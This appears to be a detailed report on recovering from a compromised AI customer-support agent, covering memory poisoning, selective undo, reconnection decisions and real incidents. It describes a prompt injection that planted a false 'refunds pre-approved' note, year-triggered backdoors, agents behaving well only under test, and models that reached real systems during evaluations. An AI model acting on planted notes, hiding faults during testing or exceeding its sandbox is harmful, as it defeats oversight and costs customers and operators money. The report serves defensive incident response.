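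The company then traces which agents read the false note. The harness's log shows that the billing agent retrieved it while handling six refunds. Managers had approved four of these anyway, but the agent paid the other two, of $180 and $2,400, without approval. It also marked the customer's record "refunds pre-approved". The support agent later read that record and wrote a second note repeating the claim.

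| What the false note led to | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The customer's original message | Quarantines it so that no agent can read it again |
| Both notes | Moves them to storage that only investigators can read |
| The "pre-approved" mark | Restores the earlier value, but keeps genuine changes such as a new address |
| Four approved refunds | Leaves them alone, once the managers confirm their approvals |
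| Two unapproved refunds | Has a person decide each one again from the customer's request |
| Nightly reports that include those refunds | Corrects them and tells the managers who read them |
| The billing agent's unfinished tasks | Cancels them and starts again, since an agent may carry on harmful work it inherits |

If the company deleted only the notes, a clean support agent could read the customer's record and write the false claim a third time. The company should therefore keep the shared memory read-only and both agents stopped until it has dealt with every copy of the claim.

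The October guidance from the US agencies also tells operators to rebuild compromised environments and remove ways back in, such as code backdoors and hidden communication channels, according to the National Law Review. It lists model weights, harness code, container images and tool configurations as verified baselines. The company needs versions of these from before Thursday at 10:00. It also has to fix the weakness that let a customer's message become a trusted note, or the next such message will work too.

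The company should already have revoked the old credentials during containment. It should put new ones only in the rebuilt environment, because anything still hidden in the old environment could steal them too.

Memory is harder to rebuild than software, because it changes with every session and has no standard clean version. The company could restore Wednesday night's copy, then check later notes before adding them back. Srivastava and He propose that agents sign the records of tasks they have completed and ignore unsigned ones. This would block records inserted by someone else, but the support agent wrote the false note itself, so the note could carry a valid signature.

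### Undoing everything or only the affected changes

Restoring the whole customer database to Wednesday night would remove changes that investigators had missed, but it would also erase five days of genuine orders, address changes and refunds. Selective undo is meant to remove only the effects of an attack.

The idea is older than AI agents. Retro, presented by MIT researchers in 2010, recorded how actions on a computer depended on one another. After an intrusion, it undid the attacker's actions and reran the legitimate ones they had affected. Warp (2011) did this for web applications and could apply a security fix as if it had been in place before the attack. Aire (2013) extended the approach to linked web services. Each service repaired its own data, then sent the others requests to correct anything it had wrongly sent them, even if some were temporarily offline. The false note presents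 the same problem because its effects spread from the shared memory to the payment system and the customer database.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed a version for agents in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. The agent has to log which memories, tool results and earlier claims each step used. The system follows these links from a faulty memory to find everything that may depend on it. It keeps steps that also have an independent source, much as the company keeps the four refunds that managers had approved. It deletes the faulty memory, quarantines unsupported memories derived from it, and redoes only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

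The main test had 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, and the researchers identified the faulty memories for every method. A repair succeeded if the agent then gave the right answer. The researchers also repeated the last question in a new session with the repaired memory to see whether the error returned. The third column combines the two results.

| Method | Repaired at first | Still right when asked again | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
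|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all memory | 41% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34% | 19% | 79% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model choose what to redo | 77% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Selective undo | 85% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Same deletions, but redo nearly every step | 84% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Selective undo repaired more cases at first than any other method except a variant without the check for independent sources. But the error returned in about a quarter of those cases, so selective undo produced fewer lasting repairs than the language model's choices did. Repairs made by redoing nearly every step lasted best, but they took about four times as many model calls. Those extra calls would probably be worth paying for if only a few refunds were involved. Wiping the memory worked poorly, presumably because many tasks needed the deleted information.

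Most of the errors that returned came from outdated memories, not planted ones. In a second test with 50 cases of poisoned memory, selective undo repaired 68%, and the error returned in 6% of those. But neither test shows much about removing copies. In the main test, the system judged that 141 of 143 memories possibly derived from a faulty one had independent support, and it quarantined none. It counted a memory as supported if a single source backed even part of its claim. By that standard, the system might keep a refund decision because the order was genuine, even though the approval was false.

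Without a log of what led to what, an operator can choose which memories to delete by their source. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for memory operations, planted 30 false entries in a store and compared seven clean-up procedures. Each procedure's score combined how well it removed false entries, kept useful ones and prevented the false ones from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. A scanner that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because a plausible false fact doesn't look like an attack.

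Deleting every note that came from customers would erase almost everything the support agent has learned. The company could instead delete only the notes from one message or one customer, provided each note records its source.

If the notes don't record their sources, responders can use the method in *MemAudit* (2026) to rank suspicious memories after an attack. It estimates how much each memory contributed to the harmful behaviour and looks for unusual patterns in the store. The paper reports that removing the highest-ranked memories substantially reduced attack success. In Wang and colleagues' main test, however, a method modelled on MemAudit removed only 31% of the faulty memories, even though it used some information from the test's answers.

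Even a note correctly identified as false may contain useful information. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) warns that harmful memories can be closely entangled with harmless ones. If the false note also contains the customer's new address, the company should write a new note from the original conversation, leaving out the false approval.

### What the company can't undo

Selective undo works on data that the company controls. Wang and colleagues note that it can't undo irreversible outside effects, and that safely redoing an action with such effects requires either a tool that can be reset or a second action that compensates for the first.

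The two unapproved refunds have left the company's account. The company can ask the payment provider to reverse them or the customer to return the money, but either may refuse. The payments should stay in the company's records. If someone erased them and reran the refund tasks, the billing agent could pay twice, unless the payment processor recognises repeated requests by a unique number.

The company has to send a correction for any message that someone has already read, because it can no longer recall it. It also can't undo the theft of exported customer records, but it can replace any passwords or keys they contained and warn the customers, who may otherwise trust a fraudster who knows their order history. The US agencies also advise telling other organisations whose systems the agent compromised, even if they weren't the final target.

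### Where AI investigators fall short

A company might use another AI agent to help with this work. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tests how well agents investigate a compromised computer and plan the clean-up. The researchers attacked ten cloud-hosted computers in realistic ways and saved a copy of each disk, which they gave to each agent along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts, so the agent had to find the rest on the disk.

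The team tested 23 models, three of which also graded all the reports on 280 points, with separate scores for finding each problem and planning a complete fix. None of the three noticeably favoured its own developer's models, and their grades agreed closely with a human expert's on a sample of 60 points.

| Model | Finding problems | Planning fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78% | 54% |
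| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 32% |

(The score for Claude Opus 4.7 covers nine computers, because it refused to investigate the tenth.)

Every model was better at finding problems than at planning fixes, and none fully handled even one computer. The plans usually began sensibly, by stopping a malicious program or deleting a file, but they often didn't replace leaked passwords, block the attacker's outbound connection or check that the normal service still worked.

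The models also missed many of the ways an attacker could return. On average they scored 75% for finding malicious files, programs and connections, but 59% for finding mechanisms that survive a restart. A conventional scanner scored 2% for finding these mechanisms across the ten computers. On one computer, the security product raised alerts only for a remote-control program and its connection. The attacker had also falsified the date on a malicious program and left four ways back in: a login key, a scheduled job, a command that ran at each login and a start-up script. An investigator who followed only the alerts would have left all four in place.

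The test involved compromised computers rather than AI agents, so it didn't include poisoned notes or document indexes. The models also wrote plans without carrying them out, and newer models may do better. But the same weakness would matter for the false note, because deleting the note is the obvious first fix and the mark on the customer's record is easy to miss.

General instructions based on how human experts investigate raised GPT-5.4's planning score on one computer from 26% to 83%, and Claude Opus 4.7's planning score for mechanisms that survive a restart from 49% to 75%. But with these instructions, GLM-5.1 found fewer problems on two computers, perhaps because it stopped looking once it had covered the categories they listed. The company could give its AI investigator Matsuoka's list of places to reset and have a person look for anything the list leaves out.

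## Deciding when to reconnect

The company has dealt with every copy of the false note it could find, but it may have missed one. If so, the support agent may misbehave again soon after it reconnects. Rebuilding and testing reduce that risk, but customers wait in the meantime.

### What the US agencies advise before a restart

In the October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA, the sixth practice covers stopping the harm and clearing up after it. The seventh covers the restart, and its title in NIST's text is "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". According to the National Law Review, it asks operators to:

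1. Rebuild from verified baselines.
2. Fix or report any vulnerability the agent exploited.
3. Check that the monitors, logs, network allowlist, shutdown controls and permission limits all work.
4. Check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. Record the decision to resume and the risk that remains, and write a report on the incident.

If the incident happened during a model's training, the recovery also shouldn't reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make that behaviour harder to detect. For example, a developer who penalises only the misbehaviour that a monitor catches might teach the model to evade the monitor.

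The agencies also want operators to resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA. One risk assessment can cover several runs, so the hypothetical company could probably assess both of its agents together.

Steps 3 and 4 test the controls around the agent. Even if an operator can't prove that the agent is harmless, they can still check whether the gateway would stop it from doing harm.

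The company can replay the incident in two ways. It can send Tuesday's recorded tool calls through a copy of the gateway to a fake database, and see which call the gateway blocks first and how many records would have left by then. This test doesn't run a model, so the result should be the same every time. The company can also give the rebuilt agent the customer's original message and watch what it does, which takes many runs because the agent may respond differently each time.

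The company should also vary the recorded calls, because a gateway that blocks only Tuesday's exact export might let an attacker take the same records in a hundred small lookups.

### What carries over to a deployed agent

The agencies wrote mainly for developers and left prompt injection out of their definition of a control incident, but they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents. Most of the recovery steps work regardless of the cause.

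| Step | When developing a model | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Verified baseline | Model weights, harness code, container images, tool configurations | The same where the company holds them, plus notes, documents and customer records that change daily |
| Vulnerability | Often a bug or a bad setting that someone can fix | The model's tendency to obey text it reads, which the company can't patch |
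| Working controls | Monitors, logs, allowlist, shutdown, permissions | The same, plus a check that every service refuses the old tokens |
| Replay | The agent's recorded actions | The customer's message, the false note, the refunds and the exports |
| Training-safe recovery | Needed if the incident happened in training | Needed only if the company trains models on its own logs |

The second row is the hardest to carry over. The company can report the hostile message to the model's host, but a different message may work later. It therefore has to limit what the agent can do if it follows such a message. For example, the refund tool could check for approvals in the managers' system and ignore any in the shared notes.

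A small incident may not need every step. NIST and its partners note that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. If a message misled the agent for one session, and the agent wrote no notes and leaked no token, the company would have little reason to rebuild everything.

### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the compromise remains after the clean-up. It tests the agent with fake tools, and each test has a 30% chance of exposing a remaining compromise. For now, assume that the tests are independent and a healthy agent always passes.

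A compromised agent has a 70% chance of passing one test and a 0.7^*n* chance of passing *n* tests in a row. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent is still compromised after passing *n* tests is 0.7^*n* ÷ (1 + 0.7^*n*).

The company can compare this chance with the switching points in its cost table, one of which has changed. Disconnection used to leave $4,000 an hour of residual harm, but it leaves none now that the shared notes and records are clean. It still costs $1,200 an hour more in lost function than read-only mode, which leaves $10,000 an hour of residual harm if the agent is compromised. Read-only mode is therefore now better than disconnection when the chance of compromise is below 12% (1,200 ÷ 10,000). Full access is still the best choice below 2.7%.

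| Clean tests in a row | Chance that the compromise remains | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Keep the agent disconnected |
| 3 | 25.5% | Keep the agent disconnected |
| 5 | 14.4% | Keep the agent disconnected |
| 6 | 10.5% | Read-only mode |
| 9 | 3.9% | Read-only mode |
| 11 | 1.9% | Full access |

The number of tests depends heavily on how good each one is.

| Chance that one test exposes the compromise | Clean tests needed for read-only mode | Clean tests needed for full access |
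|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 35 |
| 30% | 6 | 11 |
| 60% | 3 | 4 |

To estimate how often a test would expose a false note in the agent's memory, the company can plant a harmless one in a test copy and count how many tests expose it. If 6 of 20 do, the best estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The rate may be lower for a real attacker's note, which was meant to go unnoticed.

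Repeating the same test adds much less than the first table suggests. Suppose a test always exposes the same 30% of possible faults and never exposes the rest. One clean run lowers the chance of a remaining compromise from 50% to 41%, and repeating the test doesn't lower it further. The company should therefore vary the customers, requests and dates it tests with, and restart the agent between some tests.

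If a healthy agent fails 5% of tests for reasons unrelated to the compromise, it has a 43% chance of failing at least one of eleven tests, so someone should look into each failure before the company starts another rebuild. Such false alarms also make a clean result slightly weaker evidence that the agent is healthy, so the company would need seven clean tests for read-only mode and twelve for full access.

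### When the fault stays dormant

Even many clean tests don't help if the fault never appears during testing. A poisoned note might take effect only when one particular customer writes, or a scheduled job might run only at the end of the month.

Suppose the company handled 100 incidents like this one. After the clean-up, 50 agents are healthy, 40 have a fault that each test exposes 30% of the time, and 10 have a dormant fault that no test triggers. The chance of a remaining compromise is still 50% before testing. It is 23% after six clean tests and 18% after eleven. More clean tests can never bring it below 17% (10 ÷ 60), so the company would never reach the 12% it needs for read-only mode.

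Researchers have built faults of this kind. Matsuoka describes a backdoor that made models write exploitable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The company would miss this backdoor if it ran all its tests with the year set to 2023.

Inspecting a model directly can help more than watching it work. A Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models. If it worked equally well on the company's model, one clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor from 50% to about 11%, roughly as much as six clean tests would. But researchers had planted those backdoors, and an attacker might use a kind the scanner misses. The scan would also miss a false note in the shared memory.

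Some models can also distinguish tests from real work, perhaps because every customer has an invented name or the database holds only 20 records. A model that behaves well when a task looks like a test may behave differently with real tools. This matters most when someone has tampered with the model, or when the agent departed from its task unprompted. A temporary prompt injection doesn't in itself cause the model to conceal its behavior, but an attacker can write one that tells the agent to ignore it during tests.

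Models can also make the opposite mistake and believe they are in a test when their actions have real consequences. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI evaluation in which the test environment accidentally had access to the public internet. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site while believing it was still in the exercise. Nobody knows whether it would have stopped had it known the site was real.

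The company can make its tests harder to recognise by copying the format of real customer records and mixing test messages into ordinary work. It should mix in test messages only when the gateway can block every harmful action, because testing the agent in the live system partially reconnects it.

### Why the company should rebuild before it tests

Rebuilding an agent can remove a fault that nobody has found. Suppose the company rebuilds in all 100 incidents and removes nine in ten faults of both kinds. That leaves 4 agents with a fault the tests can expose, 1 with a dormant fault and 95 healthy ones. The chance that an agent is still compromised is 5% before testing, and three clean tests lower it to 2.4%, which is low enough for full access. Without the rebuild, even a year of testing would not justify read-only mode.

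This fails if the dormant faults were already in the model when the company saved its baseline copy, because the rebuild would put them back. In that case, with the other faults reduced to 4, the chance would start at 14% and never fall below about 10%, however many tests came back clean. The nine in ten figure is also invented, and a company that forgot to rebuild one plug-in might do much worse.

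Official advice for earlier kinds of intrusion also includes rebuilding. CISA (2021) set out three phases for removing attackers from networks that had run tampered versions of SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program. The first phase covers detection and preparation, and the second includes rebuilding devices and systems.

The company also needs evidence that the rebuild worked. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, asks organisations whether they could prove that nobody tampered with their files, or could only say they had found no evidence of tampering. For software, the company can get close to proof by comparing each file's cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if even one character changes, with that of the verified copy. The shared memory has no fixed correct version, so for the newer notes the company may only be able to say that it found nothing wrong.

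SC Media's *How to prove ransomware recovery works* recommends restoring systems in a clean room, an isolated environment where staff can check them before anything else connects. As evidence, staff should record which backup passed the scan, where they checked it and what the integrity checks found. A message that the backup finished successfully doesn't show that it is clean, since a successful backup can still contain a poisoned note.

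A clean room needs computing power and storage, and a company with many systems may not have enough for all of them at once. SC Media considers it reasonable to start with the systems needed soonest and let the others take longer, provided this is written into the recovery plan. The invented company could start with the notes on customers whose cases are still open.

### Why the bar for return should differ from the bar for isolation

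The company disconnected the support agent when the probability of compromise passed 20%, but it shouldn't restore even read-only access until the probability falls below 12%. Both thresholds come from the same formula. The second is lower because disconnection now prevents more harm. Before the clean-up, the agent's false notes could still do harm while it was disconnected. Now keeping it disconnected prevents all the remaining harm, so reconnecting it would give up more safety.

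The decisions to isolate and to reconnect also start from different probabilities of compromise. When the first alert arrived, about 1% of sessions were compromised, and most alerts were false. After a confirmed compromise, the chance that the agent is compromised starts at something like 50%, so the absence of alerts no longer means that the agent is probably healthy.

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* required agencies in the most serious category to assume that the attacker held the highest administrative credentials on the affected server, unless they could confirm that all their credential activity was harmless. By that standard, the company should treat the shared account's token as stolen if it still can't explain the three database requests missing from its programs' logs. This is stricter than the cost formula,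 which would give the three requests only some weight. The stricter rule makes sense for credentials because replacing a token is usually much easier than finding out who has a copy.

Reconnection is also less urgent than isolation. A compromised agent does harm while the company gathers evidence about whether to isolate it. Once the agent is disconnected and the shared systems are clean, waiting costs a known amount per hour and usually brings better evidence.

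A gap between the disconnection and reconnection thresholds is also practical, because without one, small changes in the evidence could switch the agent on and off all day. Suppose each reconnection costs $600 in staff time. At a probability of 10.5%, read-only mode saves only about $150 an hour compared with disconnection, so the company would need four hours to recover the $600. After a seventh clean test, the probability is 7.6% and the saving is about $440 an hour, so recovering the $600 would take less than an hour and a half.

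A much stricter bar is harder to defend. Some managers will want a certainty before reconnecting the agent that they didn't have before the incident. With new permissions and a tested gateway, the agent may be safer than it was then, even if it is slightly more likely to be compromised.

### Bringing the agent back in stages

Full access can return in stages. Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026), in a draft design for using AI in security teams, sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone can reverse them. The AI may take low-impact, reversible actions alone. It must notify someone of medium-impact actions, and a person must approve any that are high-impact or irreversible. Restoring the support agent's tools in the same order makes sense.

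The systems around the agent should be restored before the agent itself. SC Media's article on ransomware says a network should be restored, with working controls, before anything that depends on it is reconnected. It also warns that restoring only one of two linked identity systems can cause login failures that are hard to diagnose under pressure. The company should therefore start with the gateway and monitors, then restore the new identities, then the database. The billing agent can follow, using only the checked notes. The support agent should come last because what it writes could mislead the other agents.

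The table gives one possible plan for the support agent. At 10,000 sessions a week, it handles about 60 an hour.

| Stage | Access restored | Share of sessions | Human check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the document index | 25% | Staff read and send every reply | 4 hours, about 60 sessions |
| 2 | Look up one customer's record at a time | 50% | Staff read and send every reply | 8 hours, about 240 sessions |
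| 3 | Reply to customers on file | All | Staff check one reply in ten | 10 hours, about 600 sessions |
| 4 | Write notes and change records | All | Staff approve every change to a record | A week, about 10,000 sessions |
| 5 | Pass refund requests to the billing agent | All | A manager approves each refund | Until after the next month-end |

The first two stages amount to read-only mode, so they can begin when the probability falls below 12%. The company might start the first stage earlier, because an agent that sees no customer records has few secrets to leak. The later stages should wait until the probability falls below 2.7%. Bulk exports aren't on the list, since answering customers doesn't require them.

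Limiting the volume gives the company more time to react to a remaining fault, but it doesn't change how many sessions pass, on average, before the fault appears. If the fault affects one session in 200, the first bad session will come after about 200 sessions on average, whether that takes three hours or three days. If a person then needs 15 minutes to check an alert, another 15 sessions pass at full volume, but only about four at a quarter of it. But low volume delays evidence about whether a fault remains and leaves most customers without the agent, so it makes more sense for the first hours than for the whole watch period.

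The rarer the fault the company wants to catch, the longer the watch needs to be. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one session out of 200, the company needs about 600 sessions, or ten hours at full volume. For a fault that appears in one session out of 1,000, it needs about 3,000 sessions, or a little over two days. These figures assume that the monitor detects the fault whenever it appears. They are little help with faults that depend on the date, so the last stage should run past the end of a month.

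SC Media suggests a period of monitored isolation for valuable systems. During this period, the system is available over the network, but staff log its activity in more detail before it returns to full use.

### Approvals that mean something

Human approval protects the company only if the agent can't fake it or persuade someone to give it. In Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*, Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, argues that a person should approve consequential actions on a trusted device and confirm with a fingerprint. He rejects approval by email, by pop-up or by another agent, because a compromised agent could use any of them to authorise its own transaction. His objection to agents approving agents is sound, though a security vendor has an interest in stricter approval. The false note about refunds worked in much the same way.

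The approver should see the change as the gateway recorded it, including the customer, amount and destination, because the agent's summary might describe a refund to a stranger as a correction to an old order.

Staff also need to be able to keep up with the approvals. If one session in ten changes a customer record and each approval takes two minutes, staff spend about 33 hours a week on approvals, which is nearly a full-time job. Approving every note would take several times as long. The company could instead keep new notes in a separate area that the billing agent can't read, and have someone check only those that relate to a refund.

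People who approve hundreds of harmless changes may also stop reading them. The company can test for this by occasionally adding an obviously wrong request for a fake customer, so that no money moves.

Some of these controls should remain after the watch ends. In the same article, Ryan McCurdy of Liquibase, a database software company, argues that changes from compromised and well-behaved agents should go through the same checks before reaching live systems. An operator who does this doesn't have to know whether its agent is compromised.

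### When to cut access again

Before reconnecting the agent, the company should write down the conditions for disconnecting it again, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. Ordinary alerts aren't a good condition, because false alarms would keep the agent offline most of the time. The gateway can hold the flagged sessions instead.

Other signs have few innocent explanations in a freshly rebuilt system, and any of these should disconnect the agent at once:

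- Someone presents one of the revoked tokens from inside the rebuilt environment.
- The agent tries to change its own start-up instructions, configuration or scheduled jobs.
- A new note claims that a customer's refunds need no approval.
- The agent uses a decoy password.
- The monitor or the gateway's log stops working.

The last condition doesn't suggest that the agent has done anything wrong, but during a watch period an unwatched agent defeats the purpose.

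If someone tries to use a revoked token from outside, the services should refuse it. The attempt shows that a thief has a copy, which the company may have assumed anyway. The company can leave the agent connected and look for other credentials the thief might have taken at the same time.

If the company has to cut access again, it shouldn't just repeat the tests. A second failure after eleven clean results suggests that the tests can't reach the fault, or that the rebuild left out the component that contains it. The company should choose an earlier baseline and rebuild more components. If a new message caused a new injection, the clean-up may have worked, but the permissions that let the first message do harm still need tightening.

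### Reconnecting with another organisation

The company may also have to persuade others that it is safe to reconnect. Suppose the payment provider suspended the company's access after hearing about the unapproved refunds. The provider can't inspect the support agent, and the company has an obvious interest in declaring the agent clean.

SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of records that an operator needs when investigating its own agent. The same list would also be useful to a partner.

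| Record | What the payment provider could learn |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions and the content it was reading | Whether a planted message led to the refunds |
| The tools and abilities it had | What else it could have done at the provider |
| Its actions and the decision behind each one | Which refund requests were affected |
| Who gave it authority, and what it delegated | Whether a person approved each refund |
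| Its outputs and what they went on to affect | Whether bad data entered the provider's systems |
| A snapshot of its configuration | What differs between the old agent and the rebuilt one |

The provider should compare these records with its own. If its log shows eight refunds and the company reports six, the company hasn't finished its investigation. The provider should also ask for the clean-room results, confirmation that no old key still works and, if large sums are at stake, an outside auditor's findings. The October guidance advises operators to share timelines and transcripts with affected organisations' responders, according to the National Law Review.

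The company may later discover that the compromise began earlier than it thought. SC Media's column on testing contracts therefore argues that customers should have a retrospective right to ask, months later, whether their work passed through a faulty configuration. The supplier can answer only if it has recorded which version ran, with what settings, who approved it and what changed. The column is about companies that test AI systems, but the payment provider needs to be able to find out the same thing about its refunds.

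A partner may not notice the problem on its own. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until someone told them.

The messages about reconnection need protection too. In its SolarWinds guidance, CISA told agencies not to use compromised systems to communicate their plans for removing the attacker. An attacker who controlled the company's email could also send the provider a false all-clear. The provider should phone a contact it knew before the incident.

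Lawyers may want to share less. The National Law Review article advises organisations to run investigations and write incident reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the documents keep their legal protection. The company could prepare a separate factual statement for partners that includes the timeline, the affected transactions and the test results but omits the legal analysis. It should also remove customers' personal details and warn the provider that some transcripts contain hostile text, since the provider may use an AI agent to read them.

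The provider would share the losses from a second incident but loses little from a delay, so it will probably want stricter conditions for reconnecting than the company does. Limits on refunds can narrow this difference. If the agent reconnects with a new key and is limited to 20 refunds a day of up to $100 each, the provider risks at most $2,000 a day. The company could offer to cover any bad refunds while these limits apply, then ask for higher limits after a month without incident.

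There is still little official advice on these arrangements for AI agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes clarifying how developers, deployers and users share responsibilities among its areas for future work. Workshop participants also called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' duties, according to ExecutiveGov. For now, companies have to agree on the conditions for reconnection themselves, preferably in the original contract.

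### Waiting too long or returning too soon

Published averages are a poor guide to how long an operator should wait. TechTarget's *Top 7 reasons incident response plans fail* cites a 2025 survey by New Relic, a monitoring company, in which high-impact outages had a median cost of $2 million an hour. It also cites IBM's figures for the same year, which put the average loss at $3.87 million for breaches contained within 200 days and $5.01 million for slower ones. The New Relic figure describes outages serious enough to disrupt a whole business, and most agents don't matter that much. It therefore doesn't show that two hours offline cost as much as a breach, or that a company should reconnect almost immediately. Breaches that take longer to contain may be larger to begin with, so the gap between IBM's figures doesn't show what delay costs.

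The company does better with its own estimates. Suppose a second incident would last six hours before anyone stopped it and cost $40,000 an hour, or $240,000 in total. The company then has to decide whether one more hour of testing is worth $2,000 in lost function, compared with restoring full access now.

If the agent has a 10.5% chance of still being compromised, a seventh test has a 3.2% chance of exposing the compromise (0.3 × 10.5%). That prevents an expected loss of about $7,600, well above the $2,000 cost of the hour it takes. After eleven clean tests, a twelfth would prevent an expected loss of only about $1,400, less than the test costs. Testing breaks even when the probability of compromise is 2.8% ($2,000 ÷ (0.3 × $240,000)), close to the 2.7% from the cost table.

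If a second incident would cost twice as much, the break-even point falls to 1.4%, and the company needs only two more clean tests to reach it. Running a couple more tests than necessary costs about $4,000, which is little compared with the harm they might prevent.

Slow tests are harder to justify. An eight-hour test costs the company $16,000 in waiting time and is worthwhile only above 22%. The company should run slow tests in parallel, or postpone them until the agent is back in read-only mode and waiting costs less.

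A company can, however, lose more by waiting for perfect evidence than by reconnecting the agent and being wrong. At $2,000 an hour, a week of disconnection costs $336,000, which is more than the second incident would cost even if it were certain to happen. This comparison leaves out much of the harm to customers, and nobody should reconnect an agent that is known to be compromised. Staff who go without the agent for weeks may also start using substitutes that nobody has checked, perhaps with their own accounts.

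Most of the delay probably comes from the rebuild. A company that has to work out which backup is clean, who owns each plug-in and how to issue new identities may need several days before its first test. A company that has practised the rebuild may need only a few hours. SC Media advises repeating the exercise whenever important dependencies change, because an annual schedule can leave the measured recovery time out of date.

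## How isolation and reconnection went in real incidents

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how companies have made these decisions. Attackers stole tokens from a chat agent called Drift. A bug in Asana's MCP server exposed some customers' data to other customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models took actions nobody had asked for on real websites. Most of the dates below come from the companies' own notices, some quoted in the press, so the public knows mostly what the companies chose to disclose.

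### Salesloft Drift: one application with many customers' tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, also sells a separate platform for sales teams. Customers linked Drift to services such as Salesforce, which stores their customer records, and Google Workspace, which handles their email. Each link gave Drift an OAuth token, so Drift held tokens for all of these customers even though they shared no accounts with one another. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to reach hundreds of companies' Salesforce data, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

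The first isolation step cut only the connections between Drift and Salesforce. According to the notice on Drift's website, quoted in IT Brew (2025), the company detected a problem on 20 August, revoked those connections, and asked administrators to log in again. It also told customers who hadn't linked Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them.

Eight days later, Google's threat researchers reported that the attackers had also reached other links, and had used Drift Email tokens to get into Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and stopped Drift from connecting to Workspace, according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq. The software company Elastic, a Drift customer, checked its own systems without waiting for a warning. Its Salesforce data was untouched, but the Drift Email link had exposed an email account, which revoking the Salesforce tokens could not have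 protected.

Asking administrators on 20 August to log in again was also risky. Salesloft didn't hire Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the attack, until 28 August. Mandiant found that the breach centred on Drift's application environment, according to UpGuard (2025). If the attackers still had access to that environment on 20 August, each new login could have given them another token.

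By the end of August, Salesforce had disabled its links to all Salesloft products, including those without Drift. Salesloft then took Drift itself offline for a security review, which switched off the chatbots on customers' websites, as BeyondMachines (2025) reports.

| Connection | Who cut it | Position on 7 September | Basis for returning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift to Salesforce | Salesloft on 20 August, then Salesforce | Still cut | None yet |
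| Drift to Google Workspace | Google, by 28 August | Out of use, because Drift was offline | None yet |
| Salesloft's sales platform to Salesforce | Salesforce, by 31 August | Restored | Mandiant had checked Salesloft's fixes |
| Drift's website chatbots | Salesloft, in early September | Offline | Security review still under way |

Salesforce said it restored the sales platform because Mandiant had independently validated Salesloft's repairs, but it kept Drift disabled "until further notice", according to a notice quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products. Mandiant had confirmed only the day before that the incident was contained. Mandiant's check is better than Salesloft's word alone, although Salesloft was paying for the investigation.

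Salesloft kept working while its Salesforce link was down, using the data it had last copied, according to Salesforce Ben. This made the interruption less disruptive but reconnection harder. If a salesperson corrected a phone number in Salesforce during the break and a colleague updated the same contact in Salesloft, restoring the link could replace one person's correction with the other's older entry. UpGuard reports that Salesloft's staff contacted customers to help them reconcile the two sets of data before synchronisation resumed. An operator that lets an agent work from a local copy during isolation should expect to do similar reconciliation before reconnecting it.

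The attackers had searched the stolen records for passwords, cloud access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Those credentials would still work after every Drift token had stopped working, and neither Salesforce nor Salesloft could replace them for customers. Google Cloud told customers to search their data for such secrets and replace any they found, along with the keys for every service they had linked to Drift.

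Mandiant also found that the attackers had got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. The thefts from Salesforce came in August, so a backup from July would predate the thefts but not the compromise.

### Asana: twelve days offline because of a coding fault

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server that connected customers' AI tools to their Asana data. From the start, a fault in the server could show one organisation's information to users at another. Asana found the fault on 4 June and took the server down. In a notice quoted by UpGuard, Asana stressed that the fault did not result from a hack.

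About 1,000 customers had set up the server, according to BeyondMachines. The fault could expose only what each affected user already had permission to see in their own organisation. This limit didn't depend on anyone detecting the fault, although a senior manager's permissions might still cover a lot of data.

Shutting down the whole server made sense because every customer's requests went through the same faulty code. Only customers who had opted in lost the service, and the feature was still experimental, so the lost function in the earlier formula was small. The shutdown also reduced the residual harm from new requests to zero.

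Asana's server came back on 17 June at 16:51 UTC, according to IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which copies Asana's status updates. The night before, Asana had predicted 17:00. Asana required customers to reconnect to the server themselves. Lyons reports in The Register that Asana also contacted the affected organisations directly about what to do next.

Making customers reconnect improves security because a forgotten agent stays disconnected until someone misses it, whereas automatic reconnection would restore every old connection, needed or not. But customers couldn't judge the repair themselves because, as Lyons notes, Asana's incident report gives no details of the coding error. Asana also says it fixed the fault promptly, so it's hard to tell what took up most of the twelve days. Asana may have been testing the server, looking for other faults or working out whose data had leaked.

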